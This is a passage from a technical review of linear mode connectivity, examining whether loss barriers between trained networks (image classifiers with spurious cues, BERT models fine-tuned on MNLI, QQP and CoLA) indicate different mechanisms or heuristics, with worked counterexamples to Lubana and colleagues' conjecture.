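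These experiments do support the claim in the 2022 workshop version, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, that linearly connected networks are mechanistically similar, or equivalently, that dissimilar networks are not linearly connected. Later papers have made the converse claim. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), for example, cites the 2023 paper as showing that a lack of linear connectivity indicates reliance on different attributes.

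The workshop claim also needs care, because networks without barriers between them can behave quite differently on individual images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reprints a 2022 study by Yunis and others, who found groups of networks in which every weighted average of the members had low loss. Each network was accurate, but few correct predictions were common to all of them. This doesn't refute the claim, since networks can get different examples right and still have the same invariances, as the sail and hull classifiers do.

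### Natural cues

A box in a fixed place is about as easy as a cue can be. Real backgrounds vary from picture to picture, and a network may combine them with the shape of the object, so the barrier could well be smaller with real backgrounds. Lubana and colleagues' explanation of the barrier depends on one attribute being much simpler than the other, and a stretch of water is harder to recognize than a box.

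Suitable datasets already exist. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), a paper on detecting spurious cues, uses Waterbirds, in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. Each image is a cut-out bird pasted onto a separate photograph of land or water, so researchers can replace the background without changing the bird.

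Existing training methods can produce both kinds of network. In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), heat maps for a network trained in the standard way on Waterbirds mainly highlight the background, while those for a network trained to avoid the cue highlight the bird's body. Training to avoid the cue raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 67.1% to 89.1%.

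One could measure the barrier between two such networks, but a limited search of preprints found no such test with backgrounds or textures, and no 2025 or 2026 replication of the original image experiments, though either may exist. Waterbirds classifiers usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. If both networks start from the same pretrained weights, their neurons should already be in matching order, which would help with the alignment problem. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between ordinary pairs of networks that started this way. A barrier between a background network and a bird network with the same pretrained weights as their starting point would therefore be better evidence for an effect of mechanism than the barriers measured so far.

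## Do language models with different heuristics lie in separate basins?

If you fine-tune one pretrained language model many times on the same text classification data, some copies rely more than others on a heuristic, a simple rule that usually gives the right label. This happens without anyone planting a cue in the data. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the copies' weights. They usually found no loss barrier between copies that behaved alike, but often found one between copies that behaved differently. The pattern is clear on one of their three tasks and weaker on the other two.

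The main models all start from BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning adds a small linear classifier, called the head, on top of BERT and trains the two together on labeled examples. Models fine-tuned on the same task differ only in the random seed, which sets the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

The BERT models do not all lie in one basin, even though they were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Neyshabur and colleagues had found no barriers between image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint, and some papers still assume that this holds for fine-tuned models in general. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents the finding as a theorem and concludes that any two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are linearly connected.

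### Three tasks and their diagnostic sets

In MNLI, the first task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. HANS, a diagnostic set for this task, contains pairs that mislead a model that relies on lexical overlap (checking for shared words), such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also tests for a constituent heuristic, where a model accepts that any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence follows from it. Such a model would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

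The 100 MNLI models came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). Their accuracies on MNLI all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. On the HANS pairs for which lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to training, an idea that Juneja and colleagues later examined.

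The second task, QQP, is to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with reordered words. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) gives the example of "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?". Juneja and colleagues trained 100 models on QQP.

They also trained 48 models on CoLA, a task of telling acceptable English sentences, such as "Betsy buttered the toast", from unacceptable ones, such as "Betsy buttered at the toast". The diagnostic examples come from different linguistics papers than the training examples, so they test whether a model can judge unfamiliar constructions and don't target a particular shortcut. The training script for CoLA also gave every run the same initial head, so only the order of the examples varied.

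### From barriers to clusters

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five MNLI models with the highest accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS, which they call generalizing, and the five with the lowest, which they call heuristic. Models of the same kind were well connected to each other, but the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose on the lines between generalizing and heuristic models.

Choosing the extremes may exaggerate the contrast. A fairer test is to group all 100 models by the barriers between them, without using HANS, and only then check whether the groups behave differently. For this, Juneja and colleagues introduced the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any sub-segment of the line between two models. With B for the loss barrier,

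CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over s and u of B((1−s)θ₁ + sθ₂, (1−u)θ₁ + uθ₂), with s and u between 0 and 1.

Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. The ordinary barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. But on the sub-segment between the two low points, the loss rises by 0.10, so the convexity gap is 0.10. Dips like these occurred in the in-domain loss on the lines between generalizing models. The gap is never smaller than the ordinary barrier, because setting s = 0 and u = 1 gives that barrier.

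They computed the loss at 11 points on each line, using 512 randomly chosen validation examples. Doing this for all pairs of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours.

The result is a table of gaps between pairs, which doesn't yet say where the groups are. Spectral clustering finds them in three steps:

1. Treat each model as a node in a graph and link two models more strongly the smaller the gap between them.
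2. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each model coordinates, so that strongly linked models land close together.
3. Split the resulting points into two clusters with centers c₁ and c₂.

For a model at position w, the difference ‖w − c₁‖ − ‖w − c₂‖ measures how much closer the model is to one cluster than to the other. On MNLI, this difference predicts accuracy on HANS lexical overlap. When Juneja and colleagues used only 256 validation examples, the correlation between the two weakened to −0.65, but no model changed cluster. When they used the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap, the correlation was only −0.49.

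Even when the gap between every pair of models in a cluster is small, the loss can still be higher elsewhere in the region between them. The researchers plotted the loss on planes through three models and found a bump in the middle even when all three were of the same kind, though it was smaller than on planes through models of both kinds. The word "basin" therefore fits the clusters only approximately.

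### How the clusters behave

The table gives each cluster's average scores. F1 combines the share of predicted duplicates that are correct with the share of true duplicates that the model finds. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between predicted and true labels.

| Task and measure | Cluster | In-domain score | Diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | Larger (88 models) | 0.844 | 0.301 |
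| MNLI, accuracy | Smaller (12 models) | 0.839 | 0.096 |
| QQP, F1 | Larger | 0.879 | 0.436 |
| QQP, F1 | Smaller | 0.872 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, MCC | Larger (47 models) | 0.601 | 0.537 |
| CoLA, MCC | Smaller (1 model) | 0.600 | 0.576 |

The MNLI clusters differ by half a percentage point in-domain and by about 20 points on HANS. The larger cluster, although called "generalizing", still gets about 70% of these HANS pairs wrong, which is worse than guessing. Its models' scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, so a few of them probably score as low as the best models in the smaller cluster. Under the exact definition of mechanistic similarity, neither cluster would be invariant to a change in word overlap, but the clusters differ in how strongly they rely on word overlap.

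Juneja and colleagues describe the difference as syntactic. The larger cluster does better on lexical overlap but worse on the constituent pairs, which suggests its models have learned to recognize grammatical units but rely on them too readily. The models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more like an unordered bag of words, so they rely less on the constituent heuristic. On this reading, the two clusters use different heuristics.

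This reversal also suggests that the clusters differ in more than how readily they reject an inference. Juneja and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on pairs where the inference fails tended to have lower accuracy on pairs where it holds, which a difference in readiness to reject could explain. But that difference alone would make one cluster better on both the lexical overlap pairs and the constituent pairs, whereas each cluster is better on one of them. The evidence from constituent pairs is weaker, though, because McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy varied much less outside the lexical overlap pairs.

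On QQP, the two clusters' diagnostic scores differ by only 0.012, and neither score is good. About 31% of the pairs in all of PAWS-QQP are duplicates, so a classifier that always answered "duplicate" would have an F1 of about 0.48. The proportion may differ in the part Juneja and colleagues used, but neither cluster seems to do better than a classifier that ignores its input. Cluster membership predicts the PAWS score statistically, but it is hard to say that it separates models with a working understanding of word order from models without one.

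The evidence from CoLA is suggestive but depends on a single model, which had large convexity gaps with the others and the highest diagnostic score of all 48. If these two facts were unrelated, the isolated model would have a 1 in 48 chance of also scoring highest, and a 1 in 24 chance of scoring either highest or lowest.

### Along the paths and during training

On the straight line from a heuristic model to a generalizing one, the in-domain loss has a barrier, but the HANS loss has no corresponding barrier. Juneja and colleagues easily found curves between the two kinds of model along which the in-domain loss stays almost constant while the HANS loss rises. These curves pass through many models that do well on MNLI but rely even more on lexical overlap, so a model's reliance on the heuristic can change while its in-domain performance stays good.

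On the line between two heuristic models, the HANS loss was considerably lower in the middle than at the ends, though accuracy didn't rise as consistently. A likely reason is that the averaged models give many of the same wrong answers with less confidence, which lowers the loss without correcting them.

Juneja and colleagues also clustered the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether the heuristic models would have joined the generalizing cluster with more training. Heuristic models near the boundary moved toward the generalizing cluster, while models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. The researchers conclude that basins trap training runs and that it may be possible to predict a model's final heuristic early in fine-tuning.

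The comparison covers only normal fine-tuning, so some of the models might still leave their cluster after much longer training. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that models need longer fine-tuning to generalize better to HANS, even though the extra training barely changes the MNLI accuracy of larger models.

### Other explanations for the clusters

Sharpness is unlikely to explain the barriers. If heuristic models lay in sharper minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, the loss would climb steeply along any line leaving them. Lines between two heuristic models would then have barriers too, but these models were well connected. Juneja and colleagues also measured how much the loss could rise within a very small region around each MNLI model, and this sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*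 (2023) tested a different measure of sharpness on 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds, and found that its correlation with the error on MNLI and on three HANS tasks was never above 0.04.

In-domain performance is harder to rule out as an explanation. The smaller clusters on MNLI and QQP also do slightly worse on ordinary validation examples, so their models may just be somewhat worse overall. Juneja and colleagues argue against this by noting that all 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster fall at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, while the minimum gap on MNLI is only 1.0. But these minimums depend on the best model in the smaller cluster. The gap between the two clusters' averages is larger on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.86).

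They also argue that a general lack of quality can't explain why the smaller cluster does better on the constituent pairs. This argument is stronger, but a model that has learned less syntax would probably also be slightly less accurate on MNLI, so the two explanations overlap.

For QQP, in-domain quality is clearly the better predictor. The best model in the smaller cluster is 5 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on QQP but only 0.6 below it on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues accept that something other than the PAWS heuristic may distinguish the QQP clusters. They add that the comparison may favor in-domain quality, because they computed the convexity gaps and the in-domain scores on the same validation set.

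It is also unclear whether the barrier matters more than distance. When Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the Euclidean distance between their weights, the clusters were just as visible and predicted behavior well. Barriers may cause this distance by keeping models in different basins apart, or distance may mostly determine the heuristic. Juneja and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and they show that distance rises faster with the gap within a cluster than between clusters. If distance alone set the height of the barrier, the relationship should be the same in both cases. However, they admit that the division isn't stark, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

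A later experiment suggests that the distance between two BERT models can be almost unrelated to the height of the barrier between them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same examples in the same order, after slightly changing the weights of one copy at a chosen moment, so any later difference between the copies must come from that change. In small image classifiers, copies that ended further apart also had higher barriers. In BERT models fine-tuned on CoLA or on QNLI, a task that pairs questions with sentences, there was almost no such relationship. The pairs in this experiment differ less than pairs trained with separate seeds, so the result doesn't show what Juneja and colleagues would have found if they had compared models at equal distances.

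Neuron order is the least likely explanation for the barriers, since all the models start from the same BERT weights. Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods of *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, and every neuron stayed in place. Kwok and colleagues got the same result with their BERT models. A better permutation could exist, but the case for separate basins is stronger here than for image classifiers trained from different random weights, whose neurons differ much more in order.

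### Models without clear clusters

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and with a slightly different objective. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with different seeds and found no clear clusters. These models were also considerably better on the lexical overlap pairs. *Generalization in NLI* likewise found that the smaller version of RoBERTa learns to generalize to HANS more consistently than the larger version of BERT.

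The barriers between RoBERTa models were still about as high as those between BERT models, but they no longer separated the models into groups that behaved differently on HANS. The models might differ in some heuristic that HANS doesn't test, but without evidence of one, the RoBERTa pairs count against reading every barrier as a difference in heuristic. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* nevertheless cites the study for the general claim that language models without linear connectivity have different generalization strategies, which is more than the study established.

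The clusters also weaken if one first trains only the head, with BERT's weights fixed, until it has learned the task, and then trains the whole network. Training a linear head on fixed features is a convex problem, so every run should approach the same head, whatever its random start. The convexity gaps between BERT models fell dramatically and the strong clusters disappeared, leaving one slight outlier. This suggests that the random initial head influences which basin a run enters. The CoLA result is consistent with this, since those runs all started with the same head and only one of them stood apart, but they also used a different task and training script.

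Training the head first removed most of the barriers but changed the distribution of HANS accuracies only slightly. So the link between barriers and heuristics is probably looser than the two MNLI clusters suggest.

### Seeds and larger models since 2022

Later studies confirm that the seed can determine which rule a language model learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) both train a small transformer to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The model can learn to move the main auxiliary verb, which requires grammar, or just the first one. The training questions fit both rules, and test sentences with a different structure show which one the model learned.

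*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 80 seeds for each setting and found that the test scores fall into two groups, one high and one low. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between rules even though their training loss and in-domain accuracy remained stable. If a model can change its rule without a visible change in in-domain loss, a barrier in that loss may not be what traps a run in one rule. However, these models were trained from scratch, and neither study provides evidence about the barriers between seeds.

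The main recent evidence on barriers comes from Kwok and colleagues, who confirmed that fine-tuned BERT models can end up in separate basins. They extended the finding to OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, which they fine-tuned on grade-school math problems. In both models, earlier and larger changes to the weights produced higher barriers.

More pretraining did not reliably lower the barriers. On QNLI and on RTE, an inference task like MNLI, the barriers were highest when fine-tuning started from the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining, 2 million steps. OLMo showed the same tendency. Juneja and colleagues had suggested that BERT's clusters might be a sign of too little pretraining. That could still be true, because RoBERTa models had barriers between them without forming clusters, but these results make it unlikely that longer pretraining alone brings fine-tuned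 models into one basin.

The BERT copies also differed in their internal features, and the difference grew with the barrier. Kwok and colleagues did not test whether the copies of either model used different heuristics, so their results can't show whether the OLMo barriers separate, for example, models that solve the math problems in different ways.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) covers still larger models, but it interpolated between base models and their own post-trained versions, which have had further training after pretraining. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss changed steadily along the line, with no barrier. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, interpolating only the last block of layers produced a barrier of about 2.76 nats (the unit of the usual loss). A model and its own descendant are much more closely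 related than two descendants trained with different seeds, and the study doesn't compare heuristics. A limited search found no experiment that repeats the comparison of Juneja and colleagues on a language model of this size.

### Separate basins with shared components

Even on MNLI, models in different clusters may compute much of their answer the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues took BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and QQP and removed attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, while keeping each model's predictions as close as possible to the original. They repeated this with 12 random seeds, which gave 12 smaller networks from each model.

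With half of the components removed, subnetworks of the MNLI model stayed within 3 points of its accuracy on MNLI but differed widely from one another on HANS, with accuracies from 4.1% to 50.2% on one type of constituent pair. This spread resembles the spread between seeds, although the subnetworks all come from a single set of trained weights. With 70% of the components removed, they still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS.

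Nine heads appeared in all the networks, both those that generalize and those that don't, which suggests that the heuristics don't rely on entirely separate sets of heads. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, which a model needs to do to detect lexical overlap. Removing the shared heads from the full model made its HANS accuracy much worse, so generalization depends on them too. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns to detect simple features such as repeated words, and later adds heads that use these features to detect when the overlap is misleading.

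They did not compare models from Juneja and colleagues' two clusters. If their account also holds there, the models in both clusters detect overlap with similar heads, and those in the larger cluster have more of the machinery that corrects for it. The barrier would then lie between networks that share a heuristic but differ in how much they correct for it.

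## Why would different mechanisms produce a barrier?

When two networks rely on different attributes, their neurons tend to be active on different inputs. If we average the weights of a neuron that is active on some input with those of a neuron that is not, the response weakens, so the averaged network can get that input wrong even though both originals get it right. Lubana and colleagues work out this explanation for small networks with one hidden layer, and argue that two such networks have a barrier between them if they use attributes of different complexity. Their main conjecture makes the reverse claim, that a barrier implies different mechanisms, and simple examples contradict it if we read it literally.

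### When does the loss stay at zero along a line?

The small network computes

f(x) = (1/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x),

where the sum runs over N hidden neurons, wᵢ lists the incoming weights of neuron i, and φ is the relu function. There are no biases, and every neuron has the same fixed outgoing weight, 1/N. The labels are 0 and 1. Lubana and colleagues assume that both networks fit the training data exactly, so each output equals its label and the loss, for example the mean squared error, is zero at both ends of the line.

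Neuron i is active on an input x if wᵢ · x is positive. According to their Lemma 2, the loss can stay at zero along the whole line only if, on every training input, the same neurons are active at both ends. They prove this by differentiating the output along the line, but convexity gives a shorter proof.

A function is convex if, between any two points, it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. For a fixed input, wᵢ · x is linear in the weights and φ is convex, so each neuron's response is convex in the weights, and so is the average of the responses. If both ends output the label y, then at every position t on the line

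f(x; W(t)) ≤ (1−t)y + ty = y,

where W(t) stands for all the weights at that position. The output can fall below the label on the way but can't rise above it.

Now suppose that wᵢ · x is u at one end and −v at the other, with u and v both positive. The neuron's response falls from u to zero partway along the line and stays there, so it lies below the straight line from u to 0. The shortfall is largest at a fraction u/(u+v) of the way, where it equals uv/(u+v) and lowers the network's output by 1/N of that. The other neurons can't offset this, because none of their responses can rise above their own straight lines. So if wᵢ · x changes sign for any neuron on a training input, the output there drops and produces a barrier.

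This can only happen on inputs with label 1. On an input with label 0, the output is zero at both ends and stays at zero between them, because it can't be negative or higher than the label.

The lemma is slightly too strong as stated. If wᵢ · x is positive at one end and zero at the other, the neuron counts as inactive at the second end, but its response follows a straight line and there is no shortfall. The correct condition is that wᵢ · x does not have strictly opposite signs at the two ends for any neuron. The difference matters for wide networks, which may leave many neurons almost unused.

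### A barrier between two attributes

In a small example constructed for illustration, each input is a pair (a, b). The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have label 1, and (−1, 0) has label 0. One can read the label from a, which is positive for label 1 and negative for label 0, or from b, which is zero only for label 0.

With N = 2, a network with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0) uses only a. A network with weights (0, 2) and (0, −2) uses only b, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. Both give the correct output on all three inputs. On the line from the a-network to the b-network, the weights and results are:

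| t | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output on each label-1 input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, −2/3) | 2/3 | 0.074 |
| 2/3 | (1/3, 4/3) | (1/3, −4/3) | 5/6 | 0.019 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 1 | 0 |

On (1, 1), the second neuron receives 1 in the a-network and −2 in the b-network. The formula gives a shortfall of (1 × 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3 for this neuron. This lowers the output by 1/3, which matches the drop in the table. On (1, −1), the first neuron causes the same drop. Reordering the neurons doesn't remove these drops, because the two neurons of the a-network are identical.

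### Attributes of different complexity

Lubana and colleagues generalize this with artificial data in which each attribute has a complexity K. For K = 0, a single threshold separates the two labels. For K = 4, the attribute's values fall into five bands with labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so a network needs four thresholds. The remaining coordinates of the input are noise.

Their Theorem 1 states that if two networks fit the same data using attributes of different complexity, reordering their neurons can't remove the barrier between the networks. The proof uses Lemma 2 and two other lemmas. According to Lemma 3, which restates earlier findings on simplicity bias, a network found by gradient descent is invariant to every predictive attribute except the simplest. Lemma 4 states that networks using attributes of different complexity can't have matching patterns of active neurons.

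The proof of Lemma 4 moves informally from the claim that using an attribute of complexity K means fitting 2K linear pieces to the conclusion that each neuron is active on a random input with probability 1/(2K). If so, neurons in networks with different K would be active at different rates, and no reordering could match them. But the proof assumes without justification that each neuron in a trained network handles one piece and that the pieces are equally common. The expression is also undefined for K = 0. The neurons do have different activation rates in the two-neuron example, where each neuron of the a-network is active on two of the three inputs and each neuron of the b-network on only one, so reordering can't match them there.

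Lubana and colleagues also tested the theory with networks of 512 hidden neurons, trained on 50,000 inputs with 128 coordinates each. Each input contained one attribute with K = 0 and one with K = 4. They trained some networks with both attributes predictive and others with one randomized. The networks trained with both attributes predictive relied on the simpler one, K = 0. Randomizing the K = 4 attribute left their test loss unchanged, while randomizing the K = 0 attribute increased it by about 19 times its original value.

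They then measured the loss along straight lines, on 10,000 inputs in which both attributes were predictive:

| Attributes predictive in training | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0 only, and both | No | No |
| K = 4 only, two different seeds | Yes | No |
| K = 4 only, and K = 0 only | Yes | Yes |
| K = 4 only, and both | Yes | Yes |

This experiment includes a control that the image classifier experiments lack. Alignment removed the barrier between two networks that both use the K = 4 attribute, so the barrier between networks with different mechanisms probably isn't just a failure of the alignment algorithm. The comparison is also fairer than the one between cue networks and plain networks, since every network saw both attributes during training, even if one of them was random. However, the experiment covers only one pair of complexities and doesn't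 include two different attributes with the same K.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula can't represent the K = 4 attribute. With positive outgoing weights, f is convex in the input as well as in the weights. An input in the middle band has label 1 and lies halfway between two inputs in the neighboring bands, which have label 0. If the network outputs 0 on both neighbors, it must also output 0 in the middle, because f is convex. So no network of this form, however wide, can classify all such inputs correctly from that attribute alone.

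The trained networks apparently did learn the K = 4 attribute, because randomizing it increased their loss by about 26 times its original value. They probably had something that the formula lacks, such as outgoing weights of both signs. If so, the experiment is still evidence about barriers, but the proof does not cover the networks it used.

Ordinary networks have outgoing weights of both signs, and Lemma 2 fails for them. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so their contributions cancel. If both are active at one end of the line and inactive at the other, they switch off together and the output doesn't change. More generally, when a neuron with a negative outgoing weight changes sign, it pushes the output above the straight line, which can offset a drop caused by another neuron.

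A weaker result holds for ordinary networks. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) prove that the barrier is at most a constant times how far the outputs of networks on the line deviate from the weighted average of the outputs at its ends. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the outputs and can't change faster than some fixed rate as they change. Small deviations therefore guarantee a small barrier, but the bound doesn't show that large deviations produce a large one.

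Bürgin and colleagues also study relu layers in which every neuron has large fixed weights, shared by both networks, in addition to its trained weights. The fixed weights mostly decide when a neuron is active, so few neurons change sign along the line. If the trained part is at most a fraction β of the fixed part, the layer's deviation shrinks at least as fast as β^(3/2). This fits the shortfall formula because, for small β, only about a fraction β of inputs are close enough to a neuron's threshold to switch it, and the shortfall on those inputs is itself proportional to β. The root mean square of the shortfall is then about √(β × β²), or β^(3/2).

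The theory also lacks a reliable measure of how well two networks match. Lubana and colleagues compare the share of neurons that are active in each network, which they call the Wasserstein-1 distance between activation patterns, and claim that two networks at distance zero can always be connected after reordering their neurons. But the shares can be equal even when no reordering matches the active neurons on every input. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have label 1. A network with weights (2, 2) and (−1, −1) and a network with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both output 1 on each input, with exactly one active neuron each time, so the distance is zero. However, the first network uses the same neuron for both inputs, while the second uses a different one for each. Halfway between their weights, the output on one of the inputs falls to 1/2, whichever way the neurons are ordered.

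### Which way do the claims run?

Conjecture 1 says that if two minimizers have a barrier between them that no architectural symmetry removes, the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. Lubana and colleagues present Theorem 1 as verifying this in the simplified setting, but the theorem starts from a difference in mechanism and derives a barrier. The conjecture starts from a barrier and infers a difference in mechanism. Either claim could be true without the other. The 2022 workshop version of the paper made a third claim, which is broader than the theorem:

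| Claim | Equivalent form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture 1: disconnected networks are dissimilar | Similar networks are connected | Similar networks with a barrier |
| Theorem 1: networks using attributes of different complexity are disconnected | Connected networks use attributes of equal complexity | Networks using attributes of different complexity, without a barrier |
| Workshop claim: dissimilar networks are disconnected | Connected networks are similar | Dissimilar networks without a barrier |

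The workshop claim is false in general. Suppose the training data consist of (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1) with label 0. A network whose two neurons both have weights (1, 0) uses only a, and one whose neurons both have weights (0, 1) uses only b. On the line between them, both neurons have weights (1−t, t), so the output is always 1 on (1, 1) and 0 on (−1, −1). There is no barrier, even though the a-network outputs 1 on (1, −1) and the b-network outputs 0. Lubana and colleagues accept this possibility in the 2023 paper, where they point out that any two solutions of a system of linear equations can be interpolated, whatever attributes they use.

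Conjecture 1 also fails if we read it strictly. With a single input b and N = 4, a network with weights (2, 2, −2, −2) outputs |b|, because its positive weights add up to 4 and its negative weights add up to −4. A network with weights (4/3, 4/3, 4/3, −4) also outputs |b|, for the same reason. The two networks compute the same function on every input, so they have the same invariances, however we choose the attributes.

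There is still a barrier between them. One network has three neurons that respond to positive values of b and the other has only two, so at least one neuron's weight must change sign. The best ordering pairs −4 with −2. The weights at the midpoint are then 5/3, 5/3, −1/3 and −3, and the output at both b = 1 and b = −1 is 5/6 instead of 1. It falls to 4/5 at t = 0.6. Pairing −4 with a positive weight lowers the midpoint output to 5/12. Every ordering is equivalent to one of these two.

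The outgoing weights in this example are fixed, so permutation is the only architectural symmetry. If a network can also change its outgoing weights, rescaling produces further barriers between networks with the same function. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1 can be rescaled to have incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 1/10. Both versions output 1 on the input 1, but averaging their weights gives 5.5 and 0.55, and the resulting neuron outputs about 3. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that barriers between minimizers can be arbitrarily large. The conjecture allows for rescaling by excluding barriers that an architectural symmetry removes. In practice, Lubana and colleagues set rescaling aside, as Entezari and colleagues did.

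### How rare is the equal-complexity exception?

Lubana and colleagues regard connected networks with different mechanisms as mainly a theoretical possibility. They argue that when several attributes are equally simple, gradient descent learns all of them, because it tends toward the solution with the largest margin between the classes. Training a second network to use another of these attributes would then be pointless, since the first network would already use all of them.

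The premise holds in the example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Gradient descent changes the two weights of each neuron by equal amounts, so from a small random start an active neuron ends near (1/2, 1/2) and the network uses both attributes. But gradient descent can still produce the exception. A second network, trained on data in which b is random, learns to use only a. Resetting b makes the first network fail but not the second, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. They are still connected, because the two weights of each neuron add up to 1 all along the line between them. Lubana and colleagues also randomized one attribute to make the networks for their own experiment.

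A better reason to think the exception is limited is that equal complexity isn't enough to prevent a barrier. Suppose the inputs (a, b) are the four points (±1, ±1), with label 1, and (0, 0), with label 0. A network with weights (2, 0) and (−2, 0) outputs |a|, and a network with weights (0, 2) and (0, −2) outputs |b|. The attributes a and b are equally complex. On the line between the networks, the output is |(1−t)a + tb|, which at the midpoint is wrongly zero for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If we swap the neurons of one network, the midpoint output is wrongly zero for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) instead. So when attributes need more than one threshold, equal complexity doesn't mean that the neurons are active on the same inputs.

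However, two classifiers can use different mechanisms without a barrier between them if they share everything except their last layer. Suppose one classifier's last layer relies on fixed features of the object's shape, while the other's relies on fixed features of the background. The usual classification loss is convex in the last layer's weights, so the loss at any point on the line between the classifiers is at most the weighted average of the losses at its ends. There is therefore no barrier, however much their mechanisms differ. Researchers often retrain only the last layer of a network, so such pairs can arise in practice.

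### Does the conjecture hold for wide networks found by gradient descent?

Supporters of the conjecture can reply that it doesn't cover the pair that computes |b|, which is narrow and has hand-picked weights. Lubana and colleagues consider only minimizers found by SGD, and the permutation conjecture they build on concerns wide networks.

Width does make that counterexample less likely. Suppose each neuron's sign depends on its random initial weight and is equally likely to be positive or negative. With four neurons, a three-to-one split occurs half the time. With 10,000 neurons, the share of positive neurons is almost always within two percentage points of 50%, so nearly every neuron in one network has a partner of the same sign in the other.

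*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves a version of this idea for networks with one hidden layer and the same 1/N scaling, but whose outgoing weights can also change. Two networks start from weights drawn from the same distribution and are trained independently by SGD for the same length of time. If the networks are wide enough and the training steps small enough, then with high probability the neurons can be reordered so that the output anywhere on the line between the networks is close to the weighted average of the outputs at its ends. This is possible because neurons in very wide networks evolve almost independently, so each trained network's neurons resemble a large random sample from the same distribution. Two such samples can be paired so that each neuron is close to its partner.

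The theorem's standard assumptions exclude ReLU because they require a bounded activation function, though the paper mentions a weaker condition that would be enough. For deeper networks, the paper has to assume that the weights of different neurons are independent after training.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that the two networks were trained in the same way, while the conjecture assumes only that they have the same invariances. The theorem doesn't cover networks that ignore the same attributes but differ in their training data, initial weights or length of training. It therefore supports the conjecture in one important case but doesn't prove it.

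Width may also remove barriers between networks with different mechanisms, which would count against Theorem 1. In the first example with N = 4, we can write the a-network with weights (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and the b-network with weights (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). They compute the same two functions as before, but each uses neurons that the other leaves idle. Halfway between them, the a-neurons and the b-neurons each contribute 1/2 on the inputs with label 1, so the output is 1, as it is everywhere else on the line. The loss is zero throughout, although the attributes differ in complexity. The idle neurons don't have to be exactly zero, because the shortfall uv/(u+v) is smaller than both u and v, so a neuron that is nearly idle at one end causes only a slight drop.

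Real networks seem to approach this situation when they are very wide. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained image classifiers without reordering any neurons. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the averaged network was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the originals, and for a VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, it was 1.3 points less accurate. Reordering the neurons with a standard matching algorithm gave larger drops, of 5.1 and 7.0 points. The loss barrier came close to zero only after they rescaled the averaged network's outputs, which changes its confidence but not its predicted labels.

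They explain the result by showing that at the midpoint, an averaged network with L layers outputs approximately

(1/2)ᴸ (f_A(x) + f_B(x)),

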